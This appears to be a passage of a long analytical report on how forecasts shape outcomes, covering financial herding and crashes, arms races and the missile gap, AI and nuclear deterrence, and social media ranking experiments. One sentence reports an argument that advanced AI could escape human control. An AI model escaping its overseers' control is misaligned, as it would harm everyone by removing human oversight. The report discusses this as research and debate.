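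In this example, a forecast of 7.4% volatility is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once published. A risk manager who checked the model against the outcome would therefore find it accurate. If the market were thinner, so that each 100 sold added a percentage point to volatility, it would settle at about 10.5% after the same news.

Falling prices also reduce a fund's capital, which lowers the limit on its position further. If a fund with capital of 100 holds 858 and prices fall by 5%, it loses 43 and has 57 left. With a volatility forecast of 10%, it can then hold only 245. The limit rises in calm periods. A forecast of 2.5% permits a position of 1,717 on capital of 100, so funds that follow the formula hold the most just before conditions worsen, and then have the most to sell.

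The process stops when someone is willing to buy. A pension fund with a thirty-year horizon and its own valuation method might see the lower prices as a bargain. But if it uses the same volatility model and limit as the sellers, it has to sell too. Similar models can therefore prolong a fall even if each of them is good.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries. Market intelligence suggested that sales by funds reducing their debts contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, and the British government bond market worked well. The episode is evidence about forced selling, but it doesn't show that the funds shared a forecast, because funds can hold similar positions for many reasons.

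### The crash of October 1987

The classic case of many investors selling because they followed the same model is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. In the early 1980s, the finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein began selling large investors portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses. A pension fund could in principle protect itself with put options, which give their holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, but exchanges did not offer options suited to such large portfolios. Leland and Rubinstein used option pricing theory, whose effect on markets MacKenzie studied, to imitate a put option by trading. The investor sells shares, or futures contracts on a share index to the same effect, when share prices fall and buys again when they rise.

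Portfolio insurance requires an estimate of future volatility. It also assumes that prices move in small steps and that the investor's own trades do not affect them, which is reasonable for one pension fund. But by autumn 1987, investors were using it on $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the 1988 report of a presidential task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady.

Share prices began to fall sharply on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a large American trade deficit and of a tax bill that would have discouraged takeovers. By Friday evening the Dow Jones index had lost about 10%. After a fall of that size, investors using a typical portfolio insurance formula had to sell more than 20% of their shares. On the Brady report's figures, that meant sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had so far sold less than $4 billion. They began Monday with a large backlog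 of sales, and some other traders knew about it.

On Monday 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold index futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of that day's futures volume excluding trades by market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of the roughly $21 billion of shares sold on the New York Stock Exchange. The futures, which traded in Chicago, became cheaper than the shares they represented. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall to New York. Some institutions sold early because they expected the insurers to keep selling. The Dow closed down 508 points, or 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall.

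The Brady report blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual fund groups, made worse by traders who anticipated it. The insurers sold because a formula required it, whatever the price. The formula used a volatility estimate from calmer times and didn't predict a crash, but the selling it required helped to make that estimate far too low.

Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. The insurers sold about $6 billion of shares on Monday, or 0.2% of an American market worth roughly $3 trillion. Sales of that size don't obviously explain why the market lost more than a fifth of its value. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll found that all 23 national stock markets he compared had fallen in October 1987. The American fall was the fifth smallest, although portfolio insurance was mostly an American practice. This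 is strong evidence against blaming the worldwide fall on the insurers alone. It is weaker evidence about the speed of the fall in New York, because monthly figures don't separate declines that began abroad from those that followed the American one.

Leland later helped explain how small sales could have a large effect. In a 1990 paper, he and Gerard Gennotte argued that other investors couldn't tell which sales were driven by a formula. They could mistake those sales for a sign that somebody had bad news, and lower their own valuations instead of buying. Sanford Grossman had made a related point in a paper he wrote before the crash. When investors buy real put options, the price of the options rises, which shows everyone how much demand there is for protection. If they follow formulas in private instead, nobody can see how many of them plan to sell after the same fall.

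### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm with a popular newsletter, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay co-written with Alap Shah. The essay is written as a report from June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced much white-collar work, people who have lost their jobs are spending less, US unemployment is above 10%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high. People wrote the essay, and they stated clearly that it was not a prediction (DePorre, 2026).

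The next day, the Dow fell by more than 800 points and closed at its low for the day, and only 27% of stocks rose. The index lost less than 2%, a small fraction of its fall in 1987. DePorre, a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

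Other explanations appeared within a day or two. Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026), an article with an AI agent's byline, blamed the essay but added that renewed uncertainty about tariffs had already unsettled investors. FXStreet (2026) argued that the fall was mainly a correction of investors' positions, because their expectations were already stretched. Guilfoyle (2026), in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

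These explanations could all be true, and the timing does little to separate them. The essay came out while American markets were closed, so Monday's prices reflected everything investors had read and worried about over the weekend. A better test would compare companies that would suffer in the essay's scenario with similar companies that wouldn't, after allowing for exposure to tariffs. Without such a test, the main evidence for the essay's effect is that many traders and journalists named it as the cause.

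Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms in the American market, published a rebuttal later that week. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm argued the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Even if this objection to the scenario's economics is right, the essay could still have moved prices, because an investor who found the scenario absurd had a reason to sell on Monday morning if they expected others to take it seriously. Some traders in 1987 sold ahead of the portfolio insurers for a similar reason.

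Even if the essay did cause part of the fall, a one-day drop in share prices of less than 2% does little to bring about mass unemployment in 2028, so the episode is weak evidence that a scenario can fulfil itself. It does suggest that a disclaimer offers little protection once a text has spread widely. Investors could have sold without believing the essay was a forecast, if they thought other people might act as if it were.

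### Warnings about shared models

Financial authorities have warned about both autonomous trading agents and shared models. Shared models can lead people and firms to act alike because they rely on similar outputs, even if a human approves every trade. In its 2025 report, the Bank of England describes three ways traders' positions could become more correlated. Many firms might use the same few open-source or vendor-provided models, train different models on the same data, or independently arrive at very similar designs. In a crisis, firms with similar positions and borrowed money might then have to sell the same assets at the same time. The Bank says this is partly because each firm may ignore the effect of its own sales on the market.

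The Bank also describes ways AI could make markets safer. It could help funds manage risk better, so that fewer take positions that a price fall would force them to sell. Investment managers could also use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which might make investors' holdings less alike. In the volatility example above, the effect of AI therefore depends partly on whether firms use it to set the same limit more precisely or to choose different investments.

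*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could make financial crises worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the concentration of providers and the uniformity of models. Speed is fifth, and AI's dependence on past data, which makes it struggle with unprecedented events, is lower still. Different vendors' models are likely to share this last weakness, since there is only one financial history to train them on. A bank that bought forecasts from several vendors for diversity might still find them all wrong in the same crisis.

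A survey of financial firms, published in October 2026 by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, provides some evidence on how concentrated the supply of AI is. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Financial Times reporting, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. About 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported.

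These figures don't measure the correlation between forecasts. Two banks can rent servers from the same company and run different models on them. If the servers fail, both banks lose their systems at once, which is a serious but separate risk. The 53% could come from a handful of suppliers or from dozens. To estimate the ρ in the formula above, a regulator would need to collect the forecasts, or at least the trades that followed from them. The summary of the Bank's November 2026 report mentions common technologies and providers mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk.

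The warnings about agents concern systems that place trades themselves. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that such agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison. In the October survey, however, only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. For now, AI at these firms can influence trading only through the people who read its output, as a prediction system does.

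On 15 October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he named herding as a possible risk and said the Bank's job was to watch for developments it hadn't expected. Hall was describing the present, so his statement doesn't contradict a warning about wider use.

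In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and other authorities of a wait-and-see approach that could expose the public to serious harm, according to Jones (2026) in *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*. The Bank rejected that description in a letter published in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running scenario analyses and simulations, with a focus on herding. In its reply to the committee's report, the Bank wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited, though by then Hall was himself warning about trading agents, according to Jakubowski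 (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

### Herding by language models

Some evidence suggests that advice from AI could make markets calmer. Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd as often as people do. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

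In each round, eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100, and a blue signal suggests that it is worth 0. The price starts at 50 and changes after each trade according to what the trade reveals. Traders can see the price and all earlier trades when they decide.

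In the first version of the game, everyone knows that all traders have signals. One purchase raises the price to 70 and a second raises it to 84. Because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, a trader with a white signal should always value the asset above the price and buy, while a trader with a blue signal should always value it below the price and sell.

In the second version, the price rule is based on only a 15% chance that the traders have any information, so prices move slowly. By the paper's formulas, two purchases in a row raise the price to only about 58. A trader who has a signal knows that the earlier traders probably had signals too. Even with a blue signal, which is bad news, this trader should value the asset at about 69, because the two earlier purchases probably reflect good news that outweighs it. Buying is therefore the profitable decision, so herding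 is rational in this version.

The language models relied on their own signals much more than the professionals had. In the first version, they bought on white and sold on blue in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models made trades that ignored their private signal in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

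The models were not especially good traders, though. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from the signal alone, as 70 or 30, and did not account for what the earlier trades implied. In one round, after repeated selling had pushed the price down to 15.52, a model with a blue signal valued the asset at 30 and bought it, even though the other traders' sales were evidence that it was worthless. In the second version, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did it.

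Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the models when herding was optimal. In the second version of the game, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. By contrast, models told to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits behaved much like models given no such role. A real trading firm can't know so exactly when herding is profitable, but the difference in payoffs shows why it might try to train its models to recognise such moments.

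Each trader in the experiment receives a separately drawn signal, which is the design's most important feature for correlated prediction. If eight traders follow independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, all eight will be wrong about once in 15,000 rounds. If they all buy the same signal from one vendor, they will all be wrong in three rounds out of ten. Traders who followed their signals would count as perfectly rational by the experiment's standard in both cases, but in the second case they would all trade the same way. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave the effects of many firms using similar models to other research, so their results do not resolve the Bank of England's concern about shared models.

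One of Hansen and Lee's variations shows how copies of a model can fail together. They replaced the white signal with red and the blue signal with green, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, the reverse of the usual association. Although the instructions stated these meanings clearly, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Llama 3 often bought regardless of the signal, Nova Pro mostly traded correctly, and the change made little difference to Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four. In a market where traders used a mixture of these models, some of the mistaken orders would have met correct ones, but if all the traders had used Claude 3.5, every order would have been wrong.

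## How forecasts can start or speed up arms races

In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their weapons, or to other means of beating each other, because each expects the others to do the same. A major weapon takes years to develop, so a government has to forecast what forces its rival will have by then and prepare for those. If the forecast is too high, the government builds more than it needs. The rival then sees the extra weapons and responds to them, which can start or speed up an arms race even if neither side is planning an attack.

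### A model of two cautious rivals

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each side's weapons grow in response to the other's. In a simplified version, each side keeps 10 weapons, plus 0.8 for each weapon it forecasts its rival will have. The 10 is the number it would want if its rival had none, and the 0.8 is how strongly it reacts.

If both sides forecast accurately, they settle where x = 10 + 0.8x, which gives 50 each. If both forecasts are always 10 too high, they settle where

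x = 10 + 0.8(x + 10)

which gives 90 each. Starting from 50, each side expects the other to have 60 and arms to 58. It then expects 68 and arms to 64.4. The first forecast of 60 was too high when the analysts made it, but two rounds later it is too low, and by the time both sides approach 90 it looks complacent. This isn't quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the current forecast never comes true. At 90, each side still expects the other to have 100.

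If each side reacts with strength k and overestimates by b, the error adds kb/(1 − k) to both arsenals. Each unit of error adds four weapons to each side when k is 0.8, but only one when k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the build-up never levels off. An overestimate by just one side also enlarges both arsenals. If one side overestimates by 10 and the other forecasts perfectly, they settle at about 72 and 68 weapons respectively, because the accurate side is responding to weapons that exist.

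A single overestimate does much less damage than a persistent one. If both sides overestimate once and then forecast accurately, their arsenals rise to 58 weapons, then fall to 56.4, 55.1 and so on towards 50. Real arsenals shrink more slowly, since a missile in its silo can last for decades.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was opening a dangerous lead in missiles. In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the agency's part in this "missile gap", and his declassified paper appears in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

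| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers probable | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | At that time |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. According to Military Wiki, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, including prototypes.

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile, because they could monitor its test flights, but very little about production or deployment. They reasoned that the Soviets might have deployed missiles even though there was no firm evidence of it, so they based their estimates on what they thought a sensible Soviet planner would do. In one *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department later published, they said a crucial question was whether Soviet leaders would think they could gain a decisive advantage in 1961,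 before the United States had many protected missile sites. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made more accurate ICBM estimates, which suggests that the American assumptions were at fault as well as the evidence.

In a February 1961 briefing note, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them anyway because the threat was so serious and defence planners needed something to plan against.

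Stoertz concluded that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis without causing it. He put more weight on the Soviet successes themselves and on public comparisons of possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones. He was defending his own employer's record, but the history partly supports him. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote of 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963 against 130 American ones, a bigger gap than the CIA's figures implied. John F. Kennedy had been using the phrase "missile gap" since his 1958 Senate re-election campaign.

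It is harder to say how many missiles the United States built because of the forecasts. In March 1961, six months before the correction, President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up missile programmes. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, so the administration had other reasons for expanding. However, McNamara said in a September 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The forecasts were not the only reason for the build-up, but they probably made it much easier to justify, and uncertainty made it larger.

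### The Soviet model of a coming attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in detail in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report to the White House that the US government declassified in 2015.

VRYAN compared the overall power of the Soviet Union and the United States, using 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic factors. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly results. The model's designers fixed American power at 100. They thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. They treated 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen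 to 45.

VRYAN's score measured the relative strength of the Soviet Union and the United States. The KGB's analysts treated it as a warning of war because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Since the data included the Soviet state budget, labour pool and currency reserves, Soviet economic stagnation could bring the score closer to the level they considered dangerous even if the United States did nothing.

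Soviet forces prepared for a surprise attack in these years. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order, and sometime between 1982 and 1985 the navy cut this to 20 minutes. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war, and he made watching for signs of an attack their highest priority. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge chose not to respond. The Board thought this was the right decision, although the officers had made it by instinct.

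The Board wrote that VRYAN's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". It found no evidence that the model was part of any military operational plan, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results, but a partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The Board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

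Soviet leaders also had many other reasons to be afraid. The Soviets calculated that new American missiles in Europe would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. The Soviet navy had started shortening its launch times in 1980, well before VRYAN's score reached 45. VRYAN therefore seems to have reinforced an existing fear rather than created it, though a precise and worsening score could have made that fear harder to argue against.

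Some analysts doubted that the fear was genuine. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. The Archive (2015), a research group that fought for 12 years to obtain the Board's report, regards the report as showing that the scare was real. The Board itself offered a "plausible interpretation" and asked for more research. It criticised American analysts mainly for settling on one explanation without asking how dangerous a mistake would be.

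### Whether accurate forecasts calm a race

If overestimates drive arms races, better forecasts should calm them. In the model, removing the error of 10 lowers the resting point from 90 to 50, although each round closes only a fifth of the remaining distance. The end of the missile gap is a good historical test.

The first American reconnaissance satellites, code-named CORONA, began returning film in August 1960. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, credits CORONA and other new sources with making the annual missile estimates credible enough to guide national policy. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961) reported the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile sites. A CIA essay (1975) attributes the correction of the missile estimates to spies and intercepted communications as well as photographs.

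The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* concludes that the better assessment allowed policy makers to "shift gears". It ended the fear of a Soviet lead, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the last of them in 1967. After correcting their estimates for the early 1960s, American forecasters began to err in the opposite direction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that for most of the decade they had predicted fewer Soviet ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. He took this as evidence against the idea that exaggerated fears had driven American spending. His finding doesn't fit a model in which each side always overestimates the other. The history is closer to one large mistake followed by the deployment of weapons that lasted for decades.

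Accurate knowledge on one side can also alarm the other. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Many historians think Soviet leaders sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up the difference. Accurate knowledge had its clearest calming effect in 1972, when the two countries agreed to limit their missile launchers and not to interfere with the satellites each would use to check on the other. Reliable counting made this agreement possible, though it did not produce restraint by itself.

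As in the bank-run example, an accurate forecast can help cause a bad outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models a group whose members face a shared risk and decide whether to trust forecasts of what the group will do. In this model, searching for stable, accurate forecasts is likely to lead to the worst outcome for the group.

### When finding missiles is the threat

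The photographs showed both how few missiles the Soviet Union had and where they were. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a limited first strike that would exploit this weakness. Better prediction can therefore be a threat in itself, even when it is accurate and not exaggerated.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after an attack. Nuclear powers protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on trucks and trains. A prediction system that combined satellite images, drone footage and sonar could estimate where they are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for what is then at stake. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons before they can be used, D the damage from retaliation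 if it fails, and I the cost of striking. Striking pays only if its value V to the attacker exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, this threshold is 9,100 when the strike has a 10% chance of success, 1,020 at 50%, and about 122 at 90%. Few leaders would start a nuclear war based on such a calculation, but their rivals can't be sure of that.

A state whose missiles an attacker can find may respond by building more. If it wants 20 to survive, it needs 100 when the attacker can find and destroy 80% of them, 200 at 90%, and 400 at 95%. Another response is to launch on warning of an attack, without waiting to confirm it, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

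In the RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), written after three workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security, Geist and Lohn argued that a system for tracking mobile missile launchers would be destabilising if rivals merely believed it worked. They also showed that a launcher would be hard to destroy even if its position were known when the attacker fired, because it could drive away while the warhead was in flight. To be confident of destroying it, an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight time, though one or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if fired from nearby. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would help even if the tracking software improved.

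Experts disagree about how close this danger is. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) suggests that AI could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only one use of AI, processing passive sonar signals, would improve detection. He considers the improvement modest and a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker would have to track all of a rival's mobile launchers at once and reach them before they moved, while the rival was trying to hide them. He also notes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the argument.

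Sanchez's finding is the most specific of these, and it makes a sudden loss of hidden submarines look unlikely, but governments are still trying to detect them. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network of sensors from the seabed to space. The security analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy warned in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI could spur arms races and riskier nuclear postures. Those dangers could arise even if the detection systems don't work. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, so a state that overestimates its rival's sensors may automate its own forces too early.

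Better prediction can also help defenders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a surprise attack would be less likely to succeed if AI made early-warning systems more accurate. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. Geist and Lohn imagined better intelligence allowing states to keep smaller arsenals, but only if all sides had equal access to it, had peaceful intentions and were right to trust the system.

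### The race for trading speed

Financial firms race each other to act on very short-term forecasts. When the price of a share index future jumps in Chicago, the prices of related assets elsewhere will almost certainly follow. Offers to sell those assets at the old price are briefly bargains, and the first firm to accept one takes the profit. Every competitor can make the same correct forecast, so firms compete on speed, using microwave links, undersea cables and offices beside the exchanges.

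Ordinary market data record only the winner of such a race. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) also identified the losers, using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. For the 100 largest companies, there were an average of 537 races per company per day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these companies' shares.

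An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act as a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on every £100,000. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide puts the stakes at about $5 billion a year. That figure applies 2015 data from one exchange to many others, though the London measurements themselves are unusually direct.

This race can happen even when firms judge their rivals correctly, because a firm that is a microsecond slower loses even if its forecast is perfect. When all the firms get faster, none gains an advantage. Electronic trading has made markets cheaper to use overall, so the waste comes from the contest to be first. Aquilina and colleagues attribute this contest to exchanges that process orders one at a time, and estimate that a different design could cut investors' trading costs by 17%. One such design collects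 orders over a short interval and processes them together, so a lead of a few microseconds gives no advantage.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

Some researchers think that forecasts of advanced AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), are speeding up the race to build it. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how expectations could have this effect. If whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else, and a rival will go ahead whatever you do, then waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the possible damage is no longer a reason to wait. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace. The result depends heavily on the forecast that the winner will take all, which may be wrong.

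In Richardson's model, a forecast that AI will soon be valuable raises the fixed amount each side wants regardless of its rival. Raising that amount from 10 to 15 moves the resting point from 50 to 75. A forecast that a rival is close to success affects the amount each side wants in response to its rival, and it can be wrong in the same way as the missile estimates.

There is some evidence that such forecasts matter. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI later that year. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predictions of AGI and talk of an arms race with China help justify huge investments such as Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. Geist and Lohn suggested in 2018 that projections of AI progress could become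 self-fulfilling when investment was high. They compared this to Moore's law, the forecast of steady improvement in computer chips that the industry adopted as a target.

None of this evidence separates the effect of forecasts from the effect of progress in AI. When AI systems improve, forecasters predict earlier dates and investors spend more, including investors who never read the forecasts. Companies can also invest because customers are paying for today's products. To test the effect of forecasts, researchers would need to find forecasts that changed without any news about AI, then measure how much laboratories and governments spent afterwards. Nobody appears to have done this, so the claim that forecasts have sped up AI development remains plausible but unproven.

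Writers also disagree about whether an AI race exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no race is under way yet, despite the rhetoric of AI companies' leaders, and that the risks of starting one outweigh the benefits. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *Time* in 2023 that comparing AI development to an arms race is misleading, because if advanced AI escapes human control, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that a narrative of a race has already formed and urges the United States not to provoke a real one. If these writers are right, a forecast that exaggerates how fast China or the United States is moving could do more harm than one that gives an early date for AGI, because it could persuade the other government to start racing.

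## How prediction systems change people's behaviour

Governments and traders usually know when they are acting on a forecast. Most people affected by prediction systems never see the prediction, but it can still change what they do. A ranking changes what they see, as when a social media feed puts an angry political post at the top because a model predicts that they will click on it. A score changes how institutions treat them. For example, police may send more patrols to a district where software predicts crime. People who know that a system is scoring them may also change their behaviour to get a better score, as when a borrower closes a credit card before applying for a mortgage.

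### Experiments on political feeds

Researchers have tested rankings more thoroughly than scores, mainly to find out whether social media feeds cause political polarisation. The largest experiments were on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Academics ran them jointly with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the first results in July 2023. Meta had agreed not to block any findings. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers altered the feeds of consenting users and compared their survey answers with those of users who kept the normal feed. One of the main outcomes they measured was affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

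One experiment replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 43% less uncivil content but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which more than halved the share of political news and left users knowing less about current events. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation.

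*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. For half of 23,377 users, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. These posts fell from 53.7% of what users saw to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

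The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) calculated that all three experiments found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations. By his figures, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so 0.03 is slightly more than the average yearly rise.

During the chronological experiment, Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment's report didn't mention these changes. The experiment found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. But Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on the normal feed fell by about 24% around that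 time. Without this fall, the 41% difference would have been roughly 22%. This adjustment is crude, because the two analyses define untrustworthy content differently and cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that the normal feed had unusually little untrustworthy content during the experiment.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports one that was run without the platform's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Participants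 used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added extra ones for others.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Users who saw 91% fewer flagged posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and users who saw 23% more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. While scrolling, users who saw fewer flagged posts also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on their emotions.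 *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

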